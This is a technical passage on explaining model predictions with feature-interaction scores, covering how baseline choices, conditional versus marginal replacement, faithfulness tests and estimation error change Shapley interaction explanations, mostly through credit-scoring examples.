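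Interactions also depend on the output scale. Tree ensembles for credit scoring commonly add up their trees' outputs in log-odds and then convert the total into a probability. This conversion can create interactions of every order, so an order-2 explanation can be exact for the log-odds but only approximate for the probability.

For any other model with few enough features, an analyst can run the model on every coalition. Kim and Lee's algorithm then computes the Faith-Shap scores from those outputs, taking under 10 seconds for 20 features, which form more than a million coalitions. Running the model a million times for each applicant may take far longer, especially if the baseline is a distribution and each coalition needs many runs. The scores also hold only for that applicant and that baseline.

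Two checks that require less computation can reveal a failure, though passing them doesn't prove success. The first compares two efficient indices of the same order. If their exact scores differ, the model must have interactions above that order, because otherwise both indices would equal the Möbius coefficients. The second returns each feature to its baseline in turn and compares the model's output with the output the explanation implies. In the four-factor example, this takes four extra model runs. The model's output falls to 0 each time, while the three explanations imply 1.5, 1.8 and 3.

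No one can run a large neural network on every coalition of words in a document several hundred words long, and the network has no short paths to inspect. The analyst can therefore only estimate, from a sample of coalitions, how closely the scores fit the model.

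## How the choice of baseline changes the explanation

An explanation can reproduce the model's output for every coalition and still depend on what the analyst put in place of the absent features. The loan examples so far used a single baseline profile with none of the adverse factors, but a lender could have chosen many others. For the same model and applicant, a different baseline can shrink a pair score, remove it or reverse its sign.

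### Four ways to represent an absent feature

| Type of baseline | Value of a coalition S | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Output with the applicant's values for S and one profile's values for the rest | How does this applicant differ from that one profile? |
| Marginal distribution | Average output with the applicant's values for S and the rest copied from random rows of the data | How does this applicant differ from the population, if the absent features vary independently of the present ones? |
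| Conditional distribution | Average output over people who share the applicant's values for S | How does the expected output change as someone learns more of the applicant's entries? |
| Reference group | As for the marginal distribution, with rows from one group only, such as approved applicants | What sets this applicant apart from that group? |

A fixed reference needs the least computation because the model runs only once per coalition. But according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point. Zero makes sense for the number of delinquencies but not for age, and an average profile may not describe any real person.

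The conditional distribution is the hardest to calculate. Few people in a dataset match an applicant on several entries at once, so the analyst has to estimate the average with another statistical model. Muschalik and colleagues, whose software offers both marginal and conditional replacement, note that none of the estimation methods was clearly best in a benchmark.

The choice of baseline sometimes makes no difference. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a linear model, the marginal distribution gives the same result as a fixed reference at the mean. If the features are independent, the conditional and marginal distributions also give the same result. The choice matters when the model has interactions or the features depend on each other, and credit models usually involve both.

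Using a reference group as the baseline can make part of a purely joint effect appear as single effects. Under the original loan rule, a short history and high utilization add 4 only in combination. Suppose that 30 per cent of approved applicants have neither factor, 40 per cent have only a short history and 30 per cent have only high utilization. Giving all of them a short history would raise their average output by 1.2, because 30 per cent would then have both factors. Giving all of them high utilization would raise it by 1.6. The refused applicant's explanation is therefore 1.2 for the history, 1.6 for utilization and 1.2 for the pair, whereas a fixed reference with neither factor gives 0, 0 and 4. Both explanations sum to 4 and are correct for their comparison, but a reader of the group-based one would not learn that a short history adds nothing on its own.

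### One model, one input and three different signs

The simplest model with an interaction is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂. With a fixed reference (b₁, b₂), the second difference is

I(1, 2) = x₁x₂ − x₁b₂ − b₁x₂ + b₁b₂ = (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂)

The score is positive if both features lie on the same side of their reference values, negative if they lie on opposite sides, and zero if either equals its reference value. At the input (1, 1), three baselines give three different answers:

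| Baseline | Output at baseline | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Depending on the baseline, a reader of these rows would conclude that the features reinforce each other, do not interact, or offset each other. The model's output is 0 at all three baselines, so the total to be explained is the same, and comparing the sums would not reveal the difference.

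Using a distribution as the baseline does not solve the problem. With marginal replacement or a reference group, the pair score for this model is the average of the scores against each row of the reference data. If half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (2, 0), the average is zero, even though the features interact in every comparison.

The sign can also reverse between two baselines that a lender could defend. Suppose one part of a credit model adds 2 × utilization × inquiries to the log-odds of default, and a refused applicant uses 60 per cent of their credit limit and has five recent inquiries. The lender might compare this applicant with a favourable profile that has 20 per cent utilization and one inquiry. It might instead use someone who only just qualified, an approach with some legal support. That person also has one inquiry but uses 80 per cent of their limit, which other strengths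 in the application offset.

| | Favourable profile | Just-qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization alone | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Inquiries alone | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Pair | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Sum | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The combination looks like the applicant's largest problem when the baseline is the favourable profile, but appears to help when the baseline is the just-qualified profile. The explanation changes only because the applicant's utilization is above one baseline value and below the other.

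### Interactions that come from the data

With conditional replacement, a pair can have an interaction score even if the model has no interaction at all. Take f = x₁ + x₂, and let both features be the same fair coin toss, so that they are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. This could happen if a lender recorded one yes-or-no fact in two columns. For an applicant with (1, 1), the outputs are:

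| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature present | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ present | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only x₂ present | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both present | 2 | 2 |
| Pair score | 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1 | 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0 |

Under conditional replacement, anyone who knows that x₁ is 1 also knows that x₂ is 1, so the second feature adds no information. The score of −1 correctly reflects this redundancy in the data, even though the model only adds the two numbers.

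Fumagalli and colleagues give the general formula for a linear model with two normally distributed features. If both coefficients are 1 and the variances are equal, the conditional pair score is minus the correlation times the sum of the features' deviations from their means. A change in the lender's customers could therefore change an applicant's interaction score even if the model stays the same.

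Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of feature interactions from those of dependence between features. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split a feature's importance into what it contributes alone, through interactions and through dependence on other features, and prove that their split is unique. Their scores describe a feature's importance for prediction across a whole dataset, so they would suit an auditor better than a person asking about one decision. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that, for single decisions, the part of the model's behaviour that Shapley values do not capture reflects interactions in the model under marginal replacement, but dependence between features under conditional replacement.

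### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of replacement is right. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal replacement for learning how a particular model works and conditional replacement for learning about the world that produced the data. Their experiments concern single-feature scores for linear models.

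The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can assign importance to a feature the model does not use. Chen and colleagues showed this with a model trained on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body-mass index, so marginal Shapley values gave that feature no importance, but conditional values gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use. A refused borrower who received an explanation based on conditional values might try to change something the lender's model does not use. The same property could help an auditor who suspects that a model uses apparently neutral features as proxies for a protected characteristic, although Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find such proxies.

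In a lending experiment, researchers trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change that resetting it produces. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing others, which is not always true. Paying off a card, for example, changes both utilization and total debt.

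The result was the opposite in biology. Chen and colleagues used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 than marginal scores did, because they also gave credit to informative genes that the fitted model had ignored.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) described the dispute between marginal and conditional replacement as ongoing. For tabular models, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, recommend using marginal replacement by default for decision trees and discussing the conditional version where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. This advice is sensible for pair scores too, because most people who read "these two factors interact" will take it as a statement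 about the model, and only marginal replacement or a fixed reference always gives a linear model a pair score of zero.

### Inputs that never occur

Despite its advantage, marginal replacement can create impossible applicants. To calculate the value of a coalition, the analyst combines some of the applicant's entries with someone else's, and the result can be a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. With a fixed reference, every coalition except the empty and full ones is a mixture of this kind, and some mixtures are plausible while others are impossible. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model's outputs for inputs far from its training data are extrapolation.

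Pair scores can be more exposed to this problem than single-feature scores are. Suppose again that two features are always equal in the data, and take three models that a developer might have fitted:

| Model | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (1, 0) or (0, 1) | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley values at (1, 1) | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
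| The larger of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |

The baseline here is (0, 0). All three models have the same Shapley values and make the same predictions for every person who could appear in the data. Their pair scores differ only because their outputs differ at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur in the data. In any two-feature model, raising both of these outputs by the same amount leaves the Shapley values unchanged but lowers the pair score by twice that amount.

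Conditional replacement avoids the impossible inputs, but it gives all three models the same pair score, −0.5, so the score no longer shows whether a penalty requires both factors or only one.

The mixed inputs are a defect if no real person could have those feature values. A borrower who pays off a card balance and keeps the same credit history moves from one real profile to another, and the model's output for the new profile is what the borrower wants to know. If nobody can change one feature without the other, a pair score based on changing them separately has no practical meaning. A lender would have to make this judgement for each pair, because the scores don't show whether the two features can change separately.

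Dishonest lenders could also exploit the gap between real data and the artificial inputs that attribution methods generate. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a developer can build a model that discriminates on real data but looks fair under SHAP and LIME, another attribution method. The model does this by behaving differently on the artificial inputs. The attack concerned single-feature scores, but pair scores with marginal replacement use the same kind of artificial input.

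Realistic replacements can also distort an explanation. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) shows this with the film review "plot is fun but confusing". To represent the absence of "plot", conditional replacement inserts another word that suits the rest of the sentence. A language model trained to classify sentiment gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3 per cent probability of being negative, but the probability rose to 51 per cent when "practice" replaced "plot". The new word itself affected the prediction, so a calculation that treats "plot" as simply absent will credit or blame the wrong word. Random replacement also misranked some words in this example. Lu proposes choosing replacements that give the model as little information as possible about the answer, and cautions that the paper's own pairwise scores may be unfaithful because they use random replacement.

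### How far the scores move in practice

Most of the measurements concern single-feature scores. Sarpong and Commey report a finding by Sturmfels and colleagues that, for the same model and input, integrated gradients can give most features opposite signs depending on whether the baseline is zero or the mean. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for an image-recognition model, treats testing sensitivity to the baseline as a necessary part of evaluating any method that uses one.

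There is little evidence on how the baseline affects interaction scores. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly. It introduces a fast way to estimate Shapley values and pair scores for models that take graphs as input, and tests it on 30 small molecules per baseline with three baselines: the mean of the molecule's own atoms, all zeros and all ones. It compares the estimates with exact scores computed from every coalition, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of scores have identical proportions. The similarity was at least 0.976 for single features with every baseline. For pairs, it was about 0.87 with the mean and zero baselines and 0.72 with the baseline of ones.

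*TN-SHAP-G* describes the single-feature values as robust to the choice of baseline, but only in the sense that the method estimates them well under each one. The test would not reveal whether the exact scores for the three baselines were completely different. The standard deviation of the model's output across coalitions was about 0.2 with the mean baseline and 6.5 with the baseline of ones, which suggests that they may be. The result does show that a poor baseline can make pair scores harder to estimate, in addition to changing what they mean.

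For a language model, choosing a baseline means choosing what to put in place of a removed word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) both calculate interactions by replacing words with a special mask token, on the grounds that the mask removes the word's meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. This is an empirical claim that could hold for one model and fail for another. Some language models learn by filling in masked words, but many learn only to predict the next word and may have had little or no training on masks.

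*OmniTrace* (2026), which traces the answers of multimodal models back to their sources, shows how much the choice of substitute for hidden input can matter. Replacing a random text passage with blank tokens lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.03 nats per token, which reduces the probability of each token by about 3 per cent. Replacing every token in the passage with the same average embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model) lowered it by 1.70 nats per token, which divides the probability by more than five. This larger drop was the same whichever passage was replaced, so it mainly reflected the substitute, not the passage's content. For video and audio, the two substitutes gave similar results.

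Such damage can produce a false interaction. Suppose two passages have no influence on an answer, but replacing either one with a harmful substitute lowers the answer's score by 1.70 nats. If replacing both also lowers it by 1.70, because one substitute already does all the damage, the second difference is 0 + 1.70 + 1.70 − 1.70 = 1.70. The explanation would then show strong synergy between two irrelevant passages. If replacing both lowered the score by 3.40 nats instead, the pair score would be zero. *OmniTrace* did not calculate pair scores, so how often this happens is unknown.

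*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested attribution methods for single tokens by deleting the tokens that each method ranked highest, replacing them first with zeros and then with padding tokens. With padding, one of the paper's own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against rival methods stayed the same on LLaMA and Qwen, two families of language models. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer choosing between methods, but it does not show whether the score of a particular word, let alone a pair of words, would hold up if the baseline changed.

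A claim that an explanation is "robust" may not cover changes to the baseline. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical properties that researchers want explanations to have, and defines robustness as stability when the input changes slightly. The product model's pair score is stable in this sense. With a baseline of (0, 0), moving the input from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01) changes the score only from 1 to about 1.02. But if the input stays at (1, 1) and the baseline moves to (2, 0), the score becomes −1.

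### Is disagreement between baselines an error?

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if the researcher does not state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution. Their example is x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the single-feature scores are 0.5 and 0.5 from the baseline (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from (1, 0). They conclude that both sets of scores are valid because they answer different questions. Before calling two methods inconsistent, they would check that both explain the same output and the same features, compare the baselines and value functions, and measure the approximation error.

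This is mathematically correct, and it is a good rule for researchers, who can read the specification and rerun the calculation. A refused applicant who receives a list of scores can't do either. If the list doesn't name the comparison, most readers will assume there is only one, so the display fails by Sarpong and Commey's own standard.

For the defence to hold, the applicant with 60 per cent utilization and five inquiries would need to know at least whom the lender used for comparison, how it filled in the absent entries, what a positive or negative pair score means, and whether another reasonable comparison would reverse its sign. In plain words, the lender might write, "Compared with a customer who uses 20 per cent of their limit and has one inquiry, your utilization and inquiries together raise your risk score by 3.2 points more than they would separately. Compared with a customer who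 only just qualified, they raise it by 1.6 points less than they would separately." Both sentences are true, but it is hard to see how the applicant should act on them.

The lender could more usefully report that, with one inquiry instead of five, this applicant's score would fall by 2 × 0.6 × 4 = 4.8 points. In both explanations, this is the sum of the inquiries score and the pair score, 1.6 + 3.2 under the favourable profile and 6.4 − 1.6 under the just-qualified one. It doesn't depend on the reference value for utilization, because the applicant's utilization doesn't change. The lender still has to choose a target for inquiries, but "one inquiry instead of five" is easy to state and understand. Calculating the change in score takes one extra run of the model and no interaction index.

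Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It asks for:

1. the model and the exact output under explanation, such as log-odds or probability
2. the definition of a feature, and any processing of the scores before display
3. the baseline or reference distribution
4. the value function, which fixes what "absent" means
5. the path or the method of sampling coalitions
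6. the axioms that the method satisfies and those it does not
7. the approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty
8. checks that the scores change when someone randomizes the model or its training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known ways for the method to fail in that setting

The first four items would settle many of the ambiguities in this section, and a lender could put them in ordinary language. But the checklist is for researchers who report single-feature scores, so anyone explaining interactions would also have to state the index and the order.

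The larger gap is in the checklist's ninth item. The stability measures that Sarpong and Commey suggest track how the scores respond to small input changes or random noise, so a lender could complete the whole checklist without recalculating the scores from a second baseline. For pair scores, an extra item should require the lender to do that calculation and check whether any displayed score changes sign.

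## Computational tests of faithfulness

Sarpong and Commey's checklist requires researchers to report at least one measure of faithfulness but lets them choose which. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight of the many available measures, which a computer can run without any human readers. But all eight evaluate single-feature scores or short lists of important features, so researchers who evaluate interaction scores have had to adapt them or use others.

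### Recovering known interactions

In the most direct test, the researcher writes a formula with known interactions, treats it as a black box and checks whether the explanation method finds the sets of features that interact.

In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) tested their method iShap this way. iShap sorts the features into non-overlapping groups and gives each group one score. Xu and colleagues generated random formulas, each a sum of functions of separate groups, and compared the groups that iShap found with the true ones. They scored the match with F1, which is 1 if a method finds every true group and no false ones. If age, sex, weight and height interact and the method reports only age, sex and weight, it gets no credit for the group, although it has found three of the six interacting pairs. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculated F1 over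 pairs. On both measures, iShap did better than n-Shapley values, which were computed for every subset of features and took too long to compute beyond ten features.

The design favoured iShap because every formula consisted of non-overlapping groups, the only structure that iShap can report. A credit model in which high utilization interacts separately with a short history and with recent inquiries would not fit this structure. The benchmark by Thies and colleagues includes a more neutral test, which uses synthetic models built from randomly drawn Möbius coefficients. In both tests, success shows only that a method can find the kind of interaction that the researchers put in. A trained credit model may contain other kinds, and there is no list of them against which to check a method's results.

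### Fit to masked inputs

Testing the fit to masked inputs needs no such list. The evaluator:

1. draws a sample of coalitions, preferably ones that played no part in computing the explanation
2. runs the model on each coalition, with baseline values for the absent features
3. adds up the explanation's scores for all the sets inside the coalition, which gives a predicted output g(S)
4. compares the predictions with the model's outputs v(S)

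The usual summary is

R² = 1 − Σ [v(S) − g(S)]² / Σ [v(S) − v̄]²

where v̄ is the average output. An R² of 1 means that the explanation reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average.

The original loan model has four factors and so 16 coalitions. If all of them count equally, the results are:

| Explanation | R² | Predicted effect of correcting the short history | True effect |
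|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.71 | 2 | 4 |
| Best-fitting additive explanation | 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| Interaction explanation of order 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The best-fitting additive explanation has the same four scores as the Shapley explanation and fits better only because it starts from −1 instead of 0. Adding the interaction therefore raises R² by 0.29 or 0.15, depending on which additive explanation the researcher uses for comparison, although an applicant would see the same scores in both. The best-fitting additive explanation also shows only half the effect of the most useful correction, even though its R² of 0.85 seems high.

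The gain can be much larger. For the rule that adds 6 points only when all four factors are present, the best additive explanation has an R² of 0.27, the best with pairs 0.67, and the best with groups of three 0.93. These explanations predict that correcting one factor would remove 0.75, 3 and 5.25 points respectively, but correcting it would actually remove 6.

For language models, *SPEX* reports a significantly better fit than LIME and the Banzhaf value, the best-fitting single-feature methods it tested. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, and the Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions over all coalitions equally. Both are suitable competitors because they aim at a good fit to masked inputs. SPEX also often did better than methods limited to pairs, even with few samples. This suggests that interactions among three or more words matter in these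 tasks, although methods that must estimate every pair are also at a disadvantage when samples are scarce. SPEX only matched the best higher-order methods on texts short enough to run them, so its main advantage is that it can handle longer inputs.

The method still needs many runs of the model. With the paper's settings, the number of runs needed to explain one output is about 3,840 times the logarithm of the number of features, which comes to tens of thousands for a text of a few hundred words.

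*ProxySPEX* (2025), a successor that needs fewer runs, examines how much of such an explanation a designer can discard. As the explanation kept more of its largest terms, fit rose steadily and then levelled off. For sentiment classification and image captioning, around 200 terms often fitted about as well as a much larger set.

These terms are Fourier coefficients, which differ from the interaction scores in earlier sections. The Fourier coefficient of a set is the average of the model's output over all coalitions, with the sign flipped for each coalition that lacks an odd number of the set's features. The four-factor rule has one Möbius coefficient, 6, but 16 Fourier coefficients of 0.375 each. So 200 Fourier terms may correspond to far fewer joint effects, but somebody would have to convert them before a lay reader could use them.

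### Masked inputs and real alternatives

A good fit to masked inputs is little evidence that an explanation is right about the changes people can make. If all coalitions count equally, a test on a 100-word text uses almost entirely texts with about half their words hidden, because 96 per cent of coalitions keep between 40 and 60 words. Only 100 of the roughly 10³⁰ coalitions lack exactly one word, so an explanation could be wrong about all 100 and still have an R² close to 1.

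Some researchers draw the size of the coalition at random and then its members, as *TN-SHAP-G* and Thies and colleagues do. With this sampling, about one coalition in 101 lacks exactly one word, so the same explanation of the same model can get a different R². Kim and Lee call Faith-Shap the only faithful index among the Shapley interaction indices because it minimises the error under a particular weighting of the coalitions. This property is precise but narrower than the general meaning of "faithful".

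Many real alternatives, such as reducing utilization from 60 to 50 per cent, are not coalitions, because the new value is usually neither the applicant's present value nor the baseline.

Xu and colleagues' test comes somewhat closer to real alternatives. They took two people or cases from a dataset, built a new one by choosing each feature at random from either, and predicted the model's output for it from the explanations of the original two. They ran the test on seven datasets and five types of model, including random forests and neural networks. For linear models, all methods predicted the output almost perfectly. On a credit dataset, iShap reached an R² of 0.9, while SHAP, LIME and n-Shapley values reached only 0.6 to 0.7.

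This is the clearest measured gain over single-feature explanations, but including interactions does not fully explain it. The n-Shapley explanation scored every subset of features but did no better on the credit data than the methods without interactions. How a method selects and groups interactions seems to matter more than how many it includes. As with marginal replacement, the test cases can be impossible.

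Xu and colleagues based their test on an experiment in which people used explanations to predict a model's output, but they calculated the predictions instead of asking people to make them. Their R² therefore measures how well a reader could predict the output by combining all the scores without mistakes, but not whether people actually do this.

For lending, a more useful test would start from changes that applicants actually make, such as paying off a card or correcting a misreported delinquency. The lender could run the model on each changed application and compare the change in its output with the change the explanation implies. This test would need no masked inputs, and its errors would be in units that matter to applicants.

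### Removing and keeping the important features

Other tests check whether the features that an explanation ranks highest affect the model's output. Comprehensiveness is the drop in that output when the evaluator removes those features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when the evaluator keeps only those features, so lower is better. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both measures for text classifiers, using the probability of the predicted class as the output.

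In the original loan model, the applicant's total is 9.5 log-odds points. The two tests disagree about which two factors a short explanation should name:

| Factors named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 |
| Short history and delinquency | 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 |
| Short history and high utilization | 9.5 − 4 = 5.5 | 9.5 − 5.5 = 4 |

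Delinquency and inquiries rank first on sufficiency because they raise the risk even when other factors are absent. Short history and delinquency rank first on comprehensiveness because removing the short history also cancels the effect of high utilization. The pair with the largest joint effect ranks last on comprehensiveness because, once one of its factors is removed, removing the other has no further effect.

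Deletion and insertion tests repeat these steps for longer and longer lists. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes features in order of importance and records how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, the evaluator starts from a baseline, such as a blurred copy of an image, and restores the features in the same order. In the loan model, the output falls fastest when the evaluator removes the features in the order short history, delinquency, inquiries, high utilization. Short history and high utilization are at opposite ends of this order, although the model treats them identically. An explanation that gave them equal scores would do no better, and could do worse, depending on how the evaluator broke the tie. The best order for insertion starts with delinquency and inquiries and ends with the interacting pair.

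Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. For a vector of scores φ, an input x and a random change I, it is

E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

where s is the model's output. The evaluator predicts each change in output from the scores, subtracts the actual change, squares the error and averages. If the changes in the loan model reset one factor at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. The scores 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 have an infidelity of 0, but they add up to 13.5, not 9.5. With these changes, no single-feature explanation of this model can have zero infidelity and the right total. A different distribution of changes would give different results.

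To apply deletion and insertion to interaction scores, the evaluator first has to turn the scores for features and pairs of features into an order of removal. Thies and colleagues used these tests on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. They explained 200 image–caption pairs, each with about 60 to 72 image patches and words, far too many for exact scores. For the same computing effort, their method, ProxySHAP, gave a larger area between the insertion and deletion curves than two rival methods. But all three methods estimated feature-pair scores, so the comparison shows which one estimates them better for this purpose, not whether they improve on single-feature scores.

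### Why the measures conflict

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the conflict is general. For any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there are two explanations of the same output that the measures rank in opposite orders. One small model is enough to show it. It has four yes-or-no features and an output of 20 when all are present, and resetting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The evaluator compares three explanations and takes the two highest scores in each as the named features:

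| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure, but the one with zero infidelity ranks last on the other two. The model also behaves reasonably, in that adding a feature never lowers its output.

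Interactions cause much of this conflict. In the example, resetting only the third feature lowers the output by 2 and resetting only the fourth lowers it by 1, but resetting both lowers it by 19, because each largely makes up for the absence of the other. In a purely additive model, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would always favor the same features, because a set of features contributes the same amount to the output whether or not the others are present. The tests are therefore least conclusive for the models that interaction explanations are meant to explain.

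Measures of faithfulness can disagree because researchers define faithfulness differently, or because they agree on the definition but measure it with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for another reason, that faithfulness is incompletely specified. All the measures compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, but someone could read a list of scores as a prediction of how the output changes, as a ranking, or as a selection of the features that matter. The general requirement of accuracy doesn't settle which reading to test, which altered inputs are relevant, or how to combine the results, so the evaluator has to decide.

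If Shanklin and colleagues are right, averaging several measures would not give a better estimate of an explanation's true faithfulness, because the measures do not estimate a common quantity. The evaluator has to decide what the explanation is for and justify a measure that fits. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some measures are also flawed, for example because removing words creates unnatural inputs. They consider this a separate problem, since even an error-free calculation of sufficiency would not measure comprehensiveness.

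Their conclusion still allows one measure to suit a particular question better than another. For an applicant who wants to know which single correction would help most, the relevant test is to reset one factor at a time, and by that test the loan explanation with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 2.5 is the most accurate. Sufficiency is more suitable for someone checking whether the named factors are enough to produce a high risk score. Their analysis covers single-feature scores and lists of selected features. A pair score is even more ambiguous, because its meaning also depends on which interaction index is used.

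### Estimation error

The scores discussed so far have been exact. With more than about 25 features, researchers usually have to estimate them from a sample of coalitions, unless the model's structure makes exact computation feasible, as it does for decision trees. Estimation error is the distance between an estimate and the exact score for the same model, input, index and baseline.

The leading methods now use a proxy for the model. ProxySHAP runs the model on a sample of coalitions and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the output from which features are present. It then calculates the trees' interaction scores exactly. Because these scores may differ from the model's, ProxySHAP can add a correction estimated from the differences between the trees' outputs and the model's. With the correction, the scores become exact once the sample includes every coalition.

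In a benchmark of 54 datasets, Thies and colleagues found that ProxySHAP had lower errors than the previous best methods with both small and large samples, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the explained models for tabular data were boosted trees, which may favour ProxySHAP's tree-based proxy. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the advantage also held for other models, including neural networks for text, images and graphs.

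Thies and colleagues' analysis of the correction shows why interactions are harder to estimate than the effects of single features. For n features and a fixed number of samples, the upper bound on the correction's variance grows with log n for single features, with n for pairs and with n² for groups of three. In practice, the correction improved the estimates for pairs when there were few features but could worsen them when there were many. They recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. Above that, the designer has to accept the proxy's errors or use a much larger sample.

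*TN-SHAP-G* trains a different kind of proxy, and its estimates were also more accurate for single features than for pairs. Accuracy here means cosine similarity to the exact scores for the same baseline (see the previous section).

The paper recommends the proxy's R² on held-out coalitions as a practical guide to the accuracy of the scores. Its own results show that this can fail for pairs:

| How the method represents absent atoms | R² of the proxy | Similarity for single features | Similarity for pairs |
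|---|---|---|---|
| Average features (30 molecules) | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0.868 |
| All features set to one (30 molecules) | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Average features (15 molecules) | 0.997 | 0.9999 | 0.991 |
| Atoms deleted from the molecule (15 molecules) | 0.996 | 0.989 | 0.886 |

In the first two rows, the proxy with the better fit has the worse pair scores. In the last two, the fits are almost equal, but the accuracy of the pair scores clearly differs. This is probably because large single-feature effects account for most of the variation in the output, so a proxy can fit well overall and still make large relative errors in the smaller joint effects. Errors can also accumulate, because scores for more features combine more outputs. If the proxy is wrong by at most ε for any coalition, the error can reach 2ε for a single-feature score, 4ε for a pair score and 8ε for a score for three features.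 *TN-SHAP-G* acknowledges that higher-order scores can be inaccurate even when R² is high.

Cosine similarity can miss some errors too. If the exact pair scores are 10, 1 and −1 and the estimates are 10, −1 and 1, the similarity is 0.96 although two of the three signs are wrong. Anyone showing estimated pair scores to an applicant would need to know how often the displayed signs are wrong, which neither R² nor cosine similarity measures.

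### Shortening the list

A model with d features has d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 4,950 for 100 features, so a complete explanation soon becomes unreadable. Xu and colleagues found 751 non-zero n-Shapley scores in the explanation of one bicycle-rental prediction. Even the roughly 200 terms that *ProxySPEX* often found sufficient would be far too many for a refusal letter.

iShap shortens the list by allowing each feature to appear only once:

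1. For each pair, it calculates the second difference in a sample of coalitions and uses a statistical test to check whether the average differs from zero.
2. It links the pairs that pass. Features may share a group only if links connect them, directly or through other features.
3. It chooses the grouping that minimises [f(x) − Σ v(group)]² + λ × (number of pairs inside groups), with v measured from an average output of zero. The penalty λ sets the price of larger groups.
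4. It treats each group as a single player, calculates the groups' Shapley values and reports how much of each group's effect is interaction.

Xu and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old patient with COVID-19, diabetes and hypertension. A random forest trained on 1,540 hospital patients correctly predicted that this patient would survive. SHAP gave hypertension a score of +7.1 percentage points, as if it had helped the patient survive, and n-Shapley produced 2,516 scores. iShap placed age, diabetes and hypertension in one group worth 28.8 points, of which 18.6 were interaction. The explanation is that both conditions lowered the predicted chance of survival less at 55 than in the older patients who made up most of the data.

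This is much easier to read, and it removes a misleading impression about hypertension. But the group score doesn't show whether age changes the effect of diabetes, hypertension or both. Readers can find some of this information in an accompanying graph, which marks the pairs that passed the test.

Allowing each feature only one group can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose high utilization adds 4 points when combined with a short history and another 3 when combined with recent inquiries, and no factor has an effect alone. With λ below 4.5, iShap puts all three factors in one group worth 7 points. With λ between 4.5 and 40, it groups utilization with history for 5.5 points and lists inquiries separately for 1.5. An applicant would wrongly think that inquiries raise the risk by themselves. Xu and colleagues plan to extend the method so that a feature can have several interactions.

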